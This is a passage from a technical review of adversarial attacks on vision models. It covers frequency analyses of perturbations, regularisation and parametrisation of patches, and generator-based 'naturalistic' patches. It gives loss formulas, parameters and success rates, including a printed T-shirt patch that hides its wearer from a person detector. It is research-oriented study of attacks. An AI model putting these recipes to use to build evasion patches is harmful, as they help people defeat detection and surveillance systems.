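Many researchers concluded from such observations that adversarial examples are a high-frequency phenomenon, and some proposed JPEG compression as a defence. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, tested this idea on faint perturbations, not patches. They first showed that fine detail carries information about the label. ImageNet networks trained and tested on pictures without their low frequencies still classified more than 50% correctly, although people can barely see what remains. With only the lowest frequencies left, the pictures looked like blobs of colour, but the networks still classified more than 30% correctly.

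The group then measured how sensitive a network is to each frequency. They added a single wave to every test picture:

$$\tilde{X}_{i,j} = X + r v U_{i,j}$$

$U_{i,j}$ is a wave with frequency $(i,j)$ and an $L_2$ norm of 1, $v$ sets its strength, and $r$ is randomly +1 or −1. A map of the error rate for every $(i,j)$ shows which frequencies the network is vulnerable to. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and training on noisy pictures each made networks much more robust at high frequencies and slightly less robust at the very lowest. On ImageNet, some single waves with a norm of 24 reduced accuracy to below 10%, though people could still recognise the pictures. A wave that fools a network on most pictures is a universal perturbation, and finding it requires no gradients.

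Perturbations optimised against the ordinary network contained more high-frequency energy than natural images do, while those optimised against the adversarially trained network had a spectrum similar to that of natural images. Yin and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples "are not strictly a high frequency phenomenon". They add that removing high frequencies should not stop a determined attacker, who can look for errors at the remaining frequencies.

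Zhang, Jung and Liang used such a filter in a contest that scored defences by the size of the perturbation they withstood. The filter alone raised the score from 2.0 to 15.0, compared with 10.0 for adversarial training alone and 19.1 for both together. The contest used black-box attacks, so the attackers could not tailor them to the filter. The result is therefore compatible with the argument of Yin and colleagues, which concerns attackers who adapt to the defence.

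Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, argue that the frequencies a network is most sensitive to depend on the pictures it was trained on. They also studied faint perturbations. For each validation picture, they computed how the network's highest class score responds to changes in the perturbation, and split this gradient into the 64 frequencies of the cosine transform. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks responded most strongly to high frequencies, and adversarial training moved the strongest responses towards lower ones. On ImageNet and its smaller version, Tiny ImageNet, even ordinary networks responded most strongly to low and middle frequencies. The datasets still differed in this way when the architecture was changed or the pictures were resized, so picture size is unlikely to explain the difference.

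A second experiment supports this. The group deleted 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies from the training pictures and tested the networks on normal ones. Accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 10 on Tiny ImageNet and 35 on ImageNet, so ImageNet networks depend much more on broad structure. (One detail of the method blurs the frequency limits somewhat. Attacks that keep only the sign of the gradient turn smooth waves into patterns with sharp edges, which adds high frequencies even when the attacker started with low ones.)

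Maiya and colleagues also dispute the claim, which they attribute to Yin and colleagues, that training on low-frequency perturbations does not protect against them. The two studies disagree less than this suggests. When Yin and colleagues trained a network with noise that matched the frequency content of fog, its accuracy on the foggiest pictures fell from 74% to 46%. But the same network became more robust to low-frequency waves, which is roughly what Maiya and colleagues found with adversarial perturbations. Fog evidently changes a picture in ways that noise with the same frequency content does not.

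*Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) further complicates the division into high and low frequencies. It finds significant perturbations in the finer parts of low-frequency bands, and its most efficient attack combines multiple bands.

### Universal perturbations tuned by frequency

Fine detail alone can be enough for a universal attack, even if it is not necessary. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography* (2021) describes a faint universal perturbation optimised with a filter that removes its low frequencies. The filtered perturbation changed VGG19's label on 90.1% of pictures, compared with 94.4% without the filter, and was much harder to see.

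People's weaker sensitivity to fine patterns gives the maker of a faint perturbation a reason to use them. Deng and Karam (2020), in *Towards Imperceptible Universal Attacks on Texture Recognition*, build this into the attack. Instead of a single limit on every pixel change, they set a separate limit for each of the 64 frequencies of the cosine transform, based on a model of the smallest difference that people notice. They multiply each limit by

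$$\lambda(f) = \lambda_l\,(1 - S(f)) + \lambda_h\,S(f), \qquad S(f) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(f - f_c)}}$$

The multiplier is close to $\lambda_l$ well below the cut-off frequency $f_c$ and close to $\lambda_h$ well above it. A larger $\lambda_h$ lets fine patterns exceed the visibility threshold. This strengthened the attack without making it much more noticeable.

A network turns one fixed random input into strengths for the 64 frequencies in each 8 × 8 block. The program scales these strengths to fit the limits, converts them into pixels and adds the result to a batch of pictures. It then updates the network to increase the classifier's loss. After training, the attacker needs only the finished perturbation.

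Deng and Karam tested the method on four kinds of network and six collections of texture photographs. It changed more than 70% of labels on every collection and beat existing universal attacks on four of the six. Their earlier paper, *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020), applied a similar method to natural images. A patch has no comparable reason to favour fine detail, since people can see the patch anyway and it usually has to work after being shrunk.

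### Frequencies in patches

Direct measurements of patches are rarer. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses the Haar wavelet transform, which shows where in the picture a pattern occurs as well as how fine it is. The transform repeats the halving step from the example above but also records the difference within each pair. The row 1, 0, 1, 0 has differences only at the first level, and 1, 1, 0, 0 only at the second. The paper uses six levels, which run from differences between neighbouring pixels to differences between neighbouring areas 32 pixels wide.

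The group made five patches against the detector Faster R-CNN and compared them with 16 pieces of ordinary photographs. The patches had significantly stronger contrast at the five finest levels of detail and about the same at the coarsest. Patches made against an adversarially trained version of the detector had stronger contrast than the photographs at all six levels. The extra contrast therefore extends beyond fine noise to a wide range of sizes, including areas 16 pixels wide.

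A JPEG-based filter did not help the adversarially trained detector in a test where the attacker knew about the filter. Under attack, the detector's AP was 55.5% without the filter and 52.6% with it. The filter also lowered AP on clean pictures from 96.0% to 89.9%.

A patch can also do considerable harm without strong contrasts or an unusual amount of fine detail. In another test, Zhang, Chang and colleagues restricted a patch's pixel values to a narrow range around mid-grey (about 0.415 to 0.585). The patch's wavelet contrasts were weaker than those of ordinary photographs, but it still lowered a normally trained detector's AP to 58.8%, even with the group's defence in place.

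### A patch optimised through a frequency filter

Lei, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Using Frequency Attention to Make Adversarial Patch Powerful Against Person Detector*, tried to make a patch depend less on the detail it loses when shrunk to fit small figures. Their patch is 950 × 950 pixels and the detector's input images are 612 × 612, so they always have to shrink the patch. They count people as small if they are less than 30% of the image's height, or under 184 pixels, and the patch on them is smaller still.

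Before each pasting, the program separates the patch into one brightness and two colour channels and applies the Fourier transform. It multiplies every frequency by a weight, then converts the result back into a picture. Gradient steps adjust both the patch and the weights to lower the detector's objectness scores. The group used this filter only for the first seven rounds of training, then optimised the pixels without it. They trained on 12,000 photographs of people and tested on 4,000. The table gives the share of people that YOLOv3 missed.

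| Patch | All | Large | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 19.3% | 13.6% | 20.7% |
| Random noise | 21.8% | 23.6% | 16.6% | 25.0% |
| Method of Thys and colleagues | 91.2% | 97.0% | 92.5% | 83.0% |
| Filter in the first seven rounds | 93.7% | 96.8% | 96.4% | 87.2% |
| Filter throughout | 88.0% | 94.3% | 90.9% | 77.7% |

The early filter raised success by 3.9 percentage points on medium-sized people and 4.2 on small ones, with almost no change on large ones. This is consistent with the filtered patch relying less on detail that shrinking removes. The gains on two other detectors, RetinaNet and YOLOv4, followed the same pattern, ranging from 2.6 to 6.0 points for small and medium-sized people. Saving the filtered patch as a JPEG file lowered its overall success by 5.7 points, compared with 7.6 for the patch made without the filter.

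Keeping the filter on throughout training made the patch weaker than the one trained without it. Lei and colleagues believe the filter suppressed too much of the pattern, which would fit the failure of patches with very few clusters. However, all four figures for the patch trained with the filter are within 0.01 points of those reported for the JPEG-compressed patch, so one set may have been copied by mistake.

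The cause of the gains is also less clear than the pattern suggests. The group also changed the roughness penalty, comparing each pixel with eight neighbours instead of two, so the filter may not explain all of the improvement. They chose the final patches by their success on the test photographs, which probably makes the figures somewhat too high. Nothing in the method forces the weights to favour low frequencies, and the group shows the learned weights but does not compare the spectra of the finished patches.

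### Perturbations made through a decoder

A generator might shift an attack towards lower frequencies without any explicit filter. The closest test of this is *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), by Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, but its perturbations are image-specific and cover the whole picture. The attack compresses the picture into a latent with the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, a latent diffusion model. It then changes the latent over 150 gradient steps to increase a classifier's loss, and expands the result back into pixels. At each step it averages the loss over four random resizings and crops, and every ten steps it slightly blurs the change made to the latent.

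For 100 pictures, the group subtracted the original from the altered version, applied the Fourier transform to the difference, and averaged the power over all waves of similar frequency. Power fell more steeply with frequency than for the pixel-space attacks they tested. The paper shows this in curves and images but doesn't give the share of energy in each band, so it supports the direction of the difference but not a precise size. The low-frequency changes were still noticeable. Eight participants took only 19% of the pictures altered this way for originals, about the same as for one of the pixel-space attacks, compared with 91.5% of unaltered pictures.

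Shaar and colleagues argue that the low frequencies help the attack to transfer. This agrees with an earlier finding in *Universal, transferable and targeted adversarial attacks* that low-frequency images fooled the commercial service Clarifai, while high-frequency ones failed. The latent attack, with perturbations optimised on a ResNet50, fooled four transformer networks, which have a very different architecture, on an average of 86.5% of pictures, compared with 72.8% for the best competing attack.

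However, the comparison did not control for perturbation size. According to the paper's image-quality scores, the latent attack's mean squared change was roughly three times that of the strongest pixel-space attack. Raising the latent attack's limit on pixel changes from 4 to 32 out of 255 made almost no difference to transfer, so the limit hardly restrained it. Stronger blurring of the latent, which should favour low frequencies further, reduced average success from 97.8% to 82.3%. But blurring also shrinks the perturbation, so separating the effects of size and frequency would require perturbations of equal size with different frequency content.

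## How regularisation and image parametrisation change a patch

An attacker can make a patch smoother or more recognisable without a decoder or a generator. One way is to add a penalty to the attack loss $L$:

$$\min_p \; L(p) + \lambda R(p)$$

Here $R$ measures an unwanted property of the patch $p$, such as roughness, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much attack strength the attacker will give up to reduce it. The other way keeps the loss and changes the variables. The optimisation adjusts a list of numbers $\theta$, and a fixed formula $g$, the parametrisation, turns them into a patch:

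$$\min_\theta \; L(g(\theta))$$

Adding a penalty to the loss changes which patch is optimal. Writing the patch as $g(z)$ and optimising $z$ leaves the optimal patch unchanged if $g$ can produce every patch, but it affects which patches the optimisation reaches first. If $g$ can produce only some patches, the optimisation cannot find the others.

### Total variation

The most common penalty on patches is total variation. *CDUPatch* (2025), an attack on detectors that use visible and infrared images, still has it in the usual form:

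$$TV(p) = \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{v_{i,j}^2 + h_{i,j}^2}$$

Here $v_{i,j}$ is the difference in value between a pixel and the one below it, and $h_{i,j}$ is the difference between the pixel and the one to its right. In a single row of pixels, the formula reduces to the sum of the jumps between neighbours:

| Row | Description | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | Speckle | 3 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | Sharp edge | 1 |
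| 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 | Smooth ramp | 1 |
| 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | Flat grey | 0 |

Any row of pixels that only rises from 0 to 1 scores 1, whether it rises in one jump or gradually. If a pixel is brighter than both its neighbours, darkening it by a small amount $\delta$ lowers the score by $2\delta$. A small change to a pixel whose value lies between its neighbours' values has no effect. The penalty therefore reduces specks without blurring edges. If the jumps were squared before summing, a ramp of three equal steps would score only 1/3, while a single jump would still score 1.

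The total variation penalty for a shape with a sharp outline is roughly the length of the outline times the contrast. A white square of 16 × 16 pixels on black has an outline of 64 pixels. Splitting the same white area into 64 separate squares of 2 × 2 pixels increases the total outline to 512 pixels and makes the penalty about eight times as large. Small details therefore disappear first as the weight of the penalty rises.

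The total variation penalty does not reward recognisable objects. Flat grey has the lowest possible score, and a shapeless blob gets the same penalty as a toaster if their outlines have the same length and contrast. The teddy bear in one patch by Thys and colleagues probably came from the attack loss, because they used total variation with all three of their detector losses and the bear appeared with only one. The penalty can even work against objects, since penalties on fine detail also discourage the edges that real objects have, as Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) point out in *Feature Visualization*. They studied whole images optimised to activate parts of a network. These images tend to fill with the same kind of fine noise as patches.

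Attackers mostly use the penalty for practical reasons. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022), a study of patches that hide aircraft, explains that cameras have trouble capturing large differences between adjacent pixels. The formula varies between papers, so their penalty weights are hard to compare. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025), for example, divides the sum by the number of pixels. If an attacker doubles a patch's resolution, each edge in the pattern becomes twice as many pixels long, so the sum doubles, but the average halves because the patch has four times as many pixels.

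Bagley and colleagues tested whether the penalty weakens the attack. They optimised patches against YOLOv2 with a weight of either 0 or 2.5, the value Thys and colleagues used, and found a negligible difference in digital tests. However, all these patches were made of single-colour clusters, which already rules out most speckle, so the penalty might still weaken the attack when every pixel can vary freely.

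### Printable colours

The printability penalty of Thys and colleagues adds up the distance from each pixel's colour to the nearest colour that a printer can produce. If a printer can produce only the greys 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, a pixel of 0.7 adds 0.2 to the penalty and a pixel of 0.9 adds nothing. Rearranging the pixels of a patch never changes its score, so the penalty limits the palette but has no direct influence on the pattern. For example, the row 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 scores zero although it is pure speckle.

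The penalty's effect on attack strength is unclear. Bagley and colleagues' rerun without it gave a much weaker patch than the original, even though removing a restriction should not make the best possible patch weaker. The comparison involves one patch from each of two separate training runs, so chance or other training details may explain the gap.

*Generating Visually Realistic Adversarial Patch* makes the patch robust to printing errors. Before pasting the patch $\delta$, the program changes its colours to $\lambda \delta^{\gamma}$. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 2$, for instance, a mid-grey of 0.5 darkens to 0.25, while black and white stay the same. The optimisation adjusts $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ to weaken the attack, and adjusts the patch to strengthen it under those altered colours. This resembles expectation over transformation, but uses a deliberately unfavourable colour shift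 instead of a random one.

### Staying close to a chosen picture

To make a patch show a recognisable object, the attack in *Generating Visually Realistic Adversarial Patch* starts from a real picture and limits how far each pixel can move from it. During optimisation, it also moves the patch to the nearby position where the patch is currently least effective. At the largest patch size and a limit of 16, more than 90% of the attacks succeeded on each of four ImageNet classifiers. An attack counted as a success only if the unaltered picture, pasted in the same place, left the label correct, which excludes errors caused merely by covering part of the scene. The method makes a new patch for every image, so the patches are not universal.

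A similarity loss replaces the hard limit with a penalty. Guesmi, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *DAP*, used one to make natural-looking patches that hide people from detectors. Their Dynamic Adversarial Patch (DAP) needs no generator. The program starts from random pixels and minimises

$$L_{total} = L_{det} + 4 L_{sim} + 0.5\, L_{tv}$$

$L_{det}$ is the average, over the detected boxes, of the objectness score times the score for "person". $L_{tv}$ is the total variation. $L_{sim}$ compares the patch $P$ with a chosen picture $N$, such as a photograph of a dog:

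$$L_{sim} = -\left(\frac{P \cdot N}{\|P\|_2 \, \|N\|_2}\right)^2$$

$P \cdot N$ multiplies the two pictures pixel by pixel and adds up the results. The fraction is their cosine similarity, which equals 1 if one picture is a brighter or darker copy of the other. If the chosen picture is the sharp edge 0, 0, 1, 1, the ramp has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with it and the speckle 0.5. Total variation gives the edge and the ramp the same score, but the similarity loss scores them differently because it compares the patch with one particular picture.

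Cosine similarity has a narrow range here because pixel values are never negative. Even two unrelated patches of random values between 0 and 1 have a similarity $s$ of about 0.75. Guesmi and colleagues say that they squared the similarity to slow it down, because it improved faster than the detection loss. Squaring should have the opposite effect at such values, since the slope of $s^2$ is $2s$, or 1.5 at a similarity of 0.75, while the slope of $s$ is 1.

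The choice of picture greatly affected the patch's strength. The table shows the AP of two detectors for three choices, with and without simulated creases in the patch. AP is measured against each detector's own results on clean photographs, so it is 100% without a patch.

| Chosen picture | YOLOv3, flat | YOLOv3, creased | YOLOv3-tiny, flat | YOLOv3-tiny, creased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 32.6% | 37.7% | 6.5% | 15.4% |
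| Bike | 45.5% | 47.6% | 18.4% | 24.1% |
| Cat | 38.9% | 47.3% | 42.7% | 50.1% |

To simulate a crease, the program picks a random point and direction and shifts the pixels along that direction, with the largest shift on the line through the point. The group included creases because it wanted to print the patches on T-shirts. A GAN-based patch by Hu and colleagues did nearly as well as the dog on YOLOv3-tiny when flat, with an AP of 10.0%, but AP rose to 69.2% when it was creased. Hu and colleagues had not optimised their patch for creases. When Guesmi and colleagues optimised GAN-based patches with noise, rotation and creases, AP was 21.5% or 29.8%, depending on how far the latent could move from the values typical in the GAN's training. These patches were still weaker than the dog patch, which had an AP of 15.4%, but the gap was much smaller.

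*AdvART* (Guesmi, Bilasco and colleagues, 2023) uses nearly the same method, with artworks as the chosen pictures. The next table compares both kinds of patch with the GAN-based patch and with the method of Thys and colleagues, which has no similarity loss.

| Detector | DAP | AdvART | GAN-based | Thys and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 19.5% | 20.8% | 12.1% | 2.1% |
| YOLOv3 | 32.6% | 15.8% | 34.9% | 22.5% |
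| YOLOv3-tiny | 6.5% | 34.9% | 10.0% | 8.7% |
| YOLOv4 | 24.7% | 17.7% | 22.6% | 12.9% |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 17.0% | 8.8% | 8.7% | 3.3% |

The unconstrained patches are the strongest on three of the five detectors, which suggests that making a patch resemble a picture usually weakens it somewhat. None of the natural-looking patches is consistently the strongest. DAP beats AdvART by 28 points on YOLOv3-tiny but trails it by 17 on YOLOv3, although their loss functions are similar, so comparing one such patch with one GAN patch gives only weak evidence about the two approaches.

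The AdvART paper also compares cosine similarity with the mean squared difference between pixels. Cosine similarity gave a stronger patch (an AP of 8.8% against 14%) that was also closer to the artwork (a structural similarity of 0.95 against 0.88, where 1 means identical). The two measures have different scales, so the same weight can constrain the patch more tightly under one than the other. This probably doesn't explain the result by itself, because a tighter constraint would normally bring the patch closer to the artwork but weaken the attack.

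Twenty people then rated how natural the patches looked, from 0 to 100%. The AdvART patch averaged 94%, the GAN-based patch 48% and the patch of Thys and colleagues 15%. The AdvART patch was almost a copy of the artwork, so its score probably reflects the artwork more than the method, and the paper gives no score for the unaltered artwork. Similarly, DAP's patch is a coherent dog because somebody chose a picture of a dog.

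### Optimising numbers other than pixels

Changing the variables used to optimise a patch can affect how it looks without adding a term to the loss. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) explores this idea for visualisation and art. The formula that turns the new variables into an image only has to be differentiable.

One option is to store the picture as the strengths and phases of waves. As *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes the method, the picture is

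$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(z \odot w)$$

where $z$ holds the numbers to optimise, one complex number per wave, $w$ holds fixed weights that are larger for low frequencies, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the inverse Fourier transform. Every picture remains possible as long as no weight is zero, but the waves no longer change at equal speed. Suppose the loss has the same slope with respect to the strength of two waves, one with a weight of 10 and the other with a weight of 1. The first wave's entry in $z$ has a gradient ten times as large, so it moves ten times as far, and multiplying the entry by its weight enlarges the change another tenfold. Under plain gradient descent, the first wave therefore changes 100 times as much per step.

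Olah and colleagues scale the waves that make up the image so that all frequencies have equal energy, which in photographs requires larger weights for low frequencies. They call this preconditioning because it changes the direction and speed of the search but not the location of the minima. It may still change the result, since the search can end in a different local minimum if the loss has many. They could not tell whether their method only speeds up the optimisation or also acts as a regulariser. Ordinary gradient descent kept improving as they gave it exponentially more steps, so it might eventually produce similar pictures. However, with all other regularisers switched off, optimising the waves instead of the pixels still seemed to reduce fine patterns.

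Other parametrisations prevent an attack from producing some kinds of patch. *Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks* (2025) uses Fourier coefficients to describe a closed outline instead of an image. A program converts the outline into pixels and passes the gradient back to the coefficients, so the attack can change the object's shape but cannot add speckle inside it.

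Bagley and colleagues also restrict their patches by requiring all pixels in a cluster to share a colour. Their derivation shows that each pixel receives the average gradient of its cluster. If the four pixels in a cluster have gradients 1, −1, 1 and −1, the average is zero and their colour doesn't change. Clustering a finished patch gave an AP of 30.6%, which is 8 to 14 points worse than clustering during optimisation. This makes sense because the optimiser can compensate for the lost detail only while the patch is still changing.

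### Direct Ascent Synthesis

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, build a picture from many layers of different resolution. The smallest layer $P_1$ is a single colour and the largest, $P_{224}$, has 224 × 224 pixels. The program enlarges every layer to full size and adds them up:

$$I = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\Big(\sum_{r} \text{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big)$$

The function $\tanh$ keeps the result between −1 and 1, so every pixel value of the picture $I$ lies between 0 and 1. The optimisation adjusts all the layers at once.

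Four pixels are enough to show what the sum does. Let each pixel be $p_i = c + d_i$, where $c$ is a coarse component shared by all four and $d_i$ belongs to one pixel alone. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to pixel $i$. The gradient for $d_i$ is $g_i$, and the gradient for $c$ is the sum of all four, because changing $c$ changes every pixel. A plain gradient step of size $\eta$ therefore changes each pixel by

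$$\Delta p_i = -\eta\,\Big(g_i + \sum_{j=1}^{4} g_j\Big)$$

If the gradient is uniform, (1, 1, 1, 1), every pixel moves by $5\eta$. If it alternates, (1, −1, 1, −1), its entries sum to zero and every pixel moves by only $\eta$. The table compares these movements with those of four independent pixels and of a single cluster of the kind Bagley and colleagues used.

| Gradient | Independent pixels | Pixels plus shared component | One cluster |
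|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | $\eta$ | $5\eta$ | $\eta$ |
| Alternating | $\eta$ | $\eta$ | 0 |

The shared component makes broad changes faster, but the $d_i$ alone can still produce any row of four values. The size of this advantage depends on the optimiser. Adam rescales the step for each variable, so in its first step $c$ and each $d_i$ would move by about $\eta$ under the uniform gradient. The pixels would then move about twice as far as under the alternating gradient, instead of five times as far.

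At full size the effect is much larger. Each value in a 56 × 56 layer covers 16 pixels of the picture, and the single colour in the smallest layer covers all 50,176. Nearly every layer contributes to a broad pattern, but only the largest layers can add the finest detail. A rough calculation, which treats each enlarged layer as a grid of flat blocks and ignores $\tanh$, suggests that a wave's change per step is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency, except among the finest waves.

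If the changes fall as $1/f$, even a gradient with a flat spectrum would produce a picture whose power falls approximately as $1/f^2$, as in photographs. Fort and Whitaker find roughly this spectrum in one of their generated pictures and take it as a sign that the method leads to perceptually valid pictures. However, the spectrum may come largely from the way the layers add up, and it does not by itself show that a picture contains a recognisable object.

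Fort and Whitaker optimised images against CLIP, a type of model that turns images and captions into vectors, with similar vectors for images and captions that match. Given a caption, they search for an image whose vector points in nearly the same direction as the caption's. The search takes only 100 steps of plain gradient descent. Each step averages over three CLIP models and over 32 copies of the image, each randomly shifted by up to 56 pixels and with random noise added.

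An ablation, in which researchers add or remove parts of a method to see what each contributes, compares three stages:

| Method | Result shown |
|---|---|
| Pixels alone | Noise-like adversarial pattern |
| Pixels with shifts, noise and several models | Some structure, but not coherent |
| The same with the multi-resolution sum | Natural-looking, interpretable picture |

Because the last step changes only the parametrisation, the ablation is direct evidence that a coherent picture needs no trained generator. However, the evidence is mainly displayed examples, with no human ratings or score over many pictures. Fort and Whitaker also report that the sum is not enough without the shifts and noise. Using several models helped only marginally, but some CLIP models gave poor pictures for no obvious reason. Many of the pictures used extra prompts, for example to encourage the look of computer-rendered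 scenes or to discourage written text. Without the prompts against text, the pictures tended to contain the caption written out.

Optimising an image at many resolutions also helped outside CLIP. In style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another, it produced less fine-grained noise than pixel optimisation and took fewer steps, though the paper calls this comparison somewhat subjective. The paper also says that it has no complete theory of why the method prevents adversarial patterns so effectively.

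### A test of transfer

In a follow-up, *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) measured whether other models recognise such pictures. They recorded the internal activations of Gemma 3 4B, a model that takes in both pictures and text, for a word such as "giraffe". They then optimised a 448 × 448 pixel picture to produce similar activations in the same layer. The picture was again a sum of components, from 8 × 8 pixels up to full size, and the optimisation took 600 steps with random shifts and noise.

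They repeated this for more than 100 words and seven layers, then asked GPT-5, which had played no part in the optimisation, what each picture showed. With a hint about the category ("What animal is in the image?"), GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals made from the first layer, about half of the activities and about 70% of the seasons, where guessing among the four would give about 25%. Without hints, it still recognised about 45% of the animals, but only a few pictures from most other categories. It recognised almost none of the pictures made from two of Gemma's middle layers, although another model, InternVL 3 8B, did not have this weakness.

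Wybitul and colleagues say people would not easily recognise many of the pictures that GPT-5 recognised. Some contained the target word or related text instead of an object. Transfer to another model is therefore not a reliable sign of visual coherence. The study also has no run without the multi-resolution sum, so it cannot show how much the sum contributed to transfer.

### From whole pictures to patches

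Neither study tested patches, but an attacker could use the same sum to produce a patch before the pasting step. Broad patterns would grow faster than fine ones at first and should survive shrinking better. Their early advantage might not last. Direct Ascent Synthesis takes 100 plain gradient steps, whereas Pang and colleagues optimised their patch against robot models with 14,000 Adam updates. Adam reduces the advantage, and a long optimisation gives fine patterns time to become as strong. A total variation penalty, by contrast, discourages fine patterns throughout the optimisation.

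A temporary change of variables, such as the frequency filter used by Lei and colleagues, may have a lasting effect on a patch. They switched the filter off early in training, but the finished patch had an advantage on smaller figures. The filter may have led the search towards a different local minimum, though their altered roughness penalty may also have contributed.

A recognisable picture is not necessarily a strong patch. Fort and Whitaker's pictures fill the whole image, whereas a patch has to outweigh the rest of the scene. Brown and colleagues tested an ordinary picture of a toaster, which did this badly even though a classifier can recognise a toaster. Optimising a small patch may still produce exaggerated textures, because they cause larger internal activations than a well-formed object does. Patches made from written words would probably transfer only to models that have learned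 to connect writing with objects.

The experiment with clustered patches comes closest to a test on real patches. Bagley and colleagues optimised the clustered patches on YOLOv2 and tested them on seven other detectors.

| Detector | Thys and colleagues | 4,000 clusters | 3,600 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5n | 34.6% | 27.5% | 33.9% |
| YOLOv5s | 33.3% | 37.7% | 44.2% |
| YOLOv5m | 74.1% | 62.4% | 66.5% |
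| YOLOv5l | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.1% |
| YOLOv5x | 80.7% | 78.3% | 77.8% |
| Faster R-CNN | 72.6% | 68.9% | 71.1% |
| DETR | 51.2% | 48.9% | 50.6% |

Both clustered patches transferred better to six of the seven detectors, but the average AP fell only from 60.2% to 55.9% and 59.0%. The patch with 3,600 clusters was the strongest on YOLOv2 itself but weaker than the other clustered patch on most of the other detectors. The group also tested transfer physically but considered the results too poor to report. Clustering made the patches coarser but did not make them look like objects, so the modest gain in transfer did not depend on a recognisable subject.

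## Patches produced by image generators

A similarity loss ties a patch to a single picture that somebody has picked. With an image generator, an attacker can instead search among all the dogs or flowers that the generator is able to draw. Attacks use generators in three ways:

| Design | What the attack changes | What keeps the patch natural |
|---|---|---|
| Trained attack network | The network's weights | Nothing, unless the attacker adds a penalty |
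| Latent search | The latent of a frozen generator | The generator's training pictures and a limit on the latent |
| Joint training | The patch and the generator's weights | A discriminator that compares patches with real pictures |

Deng and Karam's network for faint perturbations is a trained attack network. It never had to produce anything resembling a photograph, so using a generator does not by itself make an attack look natural. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, make a similar distinction for diffusion models, between those trained for the attack and frozen ones whose latent the attacker perturbs. (An attacker can also edit a frozen generator's inner layers, as Casper and colleagues did for their second fly patch.)

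### Following the gradient to the latent

In a latent search the patch is $P = G(z)$, where $G$ is the frozen generator and $z$ the latent. The program computes the gradient for the patch's pixels as in pixel-space optimisation, then carries it one stage further, through the generator:

$$\nabla_z L = J^{T}\, \nabla_P L$$

Each entry of the matrix $J$ is the rate at which one pixel value changes as one number in the latent $z$ changes. The program adjusts $z$ and keeps the weights of both networks fixed.

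The four-pixel picture with the score $S = 3x_1 - x_2 + x_3 + x_4$ shows what the attacker gives up. Suppose the patch covers all four pixels and comes from a toy generator with two latent numbers:

$$G(z) = 0.5 + 0.1\, z_1\, (1, 1, 1, 1) + 0.1\, z_2\, (1, 1, -1, -1)$$

The first number, $z_1$, sets the brightness, and the second, $z_2$, sets the contrast between the left and right halves. An attacker who controls the pixels directly makes the second pixel black and the others white, which raises the score by 3 compared with mid-grey. In the latent search, the gradient is 0.1 × (3 − 1 + 1 + 1) = 0.4 for $z_1$ and 0.1 × (3 − 1 − 1 − 1) = 0 for $z_2$. The search therefore only brightens the patch, which raises the score by at most 2, when the patch is pure white. It cannot darken the second pixel alone because this generator always gives the first two pixels the same value.

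### The limit on the latent

GAN training typically draws the latent from a standard normal distribution, so about 95% of the values lie between −2 and 2. The toy generator reaches pure white at $z_1 = 5$, a value that training almost never uses. A real generator's images tend to degrade at such extreme values because training did not correct them there.

Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021), in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, therefore clip every number in the latent after each step of size $\eta$:

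$$z \leftarrow \text{clip}\big(z - \eta \nabla_z L,\; -\tau,\; \tau\big)$$

In the toy example the attack gains $0.4\tau$, so $\tau = 2$ gives a gain of 0.8 and $\tau = 5$ gives a gain of 2. A smaller $\tau$ keeps the patch closer to the images the generator learned to produce but weakens the attack.

To test this trade-off on a real detector, Hu and colleagues made five patches whose latents differed in their largest value and asked ten people to rank them by naturalness. The detector's AP was lower for patches ranked less natural. They attribute this to detectors learning from large photograph collections to ignore natural variation, which leaves fewer weaknesses for a natural-looking patch to exploit. Five patches tested on one detector are weak evidence for a general rule, though the result is in the expected direction.

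Their default limit was 50, which is surprisingly loose. In 120 draws from a standard normal distribution, the largest absolute value is below 4 more than 99% of the time. A limit of 50 therefore rules out only the most extreme latents, so much of their patches' natural look must come from where the search starts and how far it moves.

### Dogs on T-shirts

Hu and colleagues mostly used BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet that takes a class label and a latent vector of 120 numbers. They fixed the label to a dog class and searched the latent space for an image that hides people from a detector. The loss was the highest product of objectness and "person" score in the photograph, plus 0.1 times a total variation penalty. They optimised the patches on 614 photographs of people and tested them on 288 others.

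The patches lowered AP to between 8.7% and 42.5% on the detectors they were optimised on, while a plain grey patch left it between 62% and 74%. Some transfer results look weaker when compared with the grey patch. Faster R-CNN's AP was 60.0% with the patch made for YOLOv4-tiny and 61.5% with the grey patch, so the dog's pattern contributed almost nothing in that case.

For a physical test, the group printed that patch on a T-shirt at 40 × 30 cm and filmed the wearer from about two metres. YOLOv4-tiny always detected a person in an ordinary shirt, but it detected the wearer of the patch in 24% of cases in a laboratory and a living room, 38% in a hallway, and 43% to 44% outdoors.

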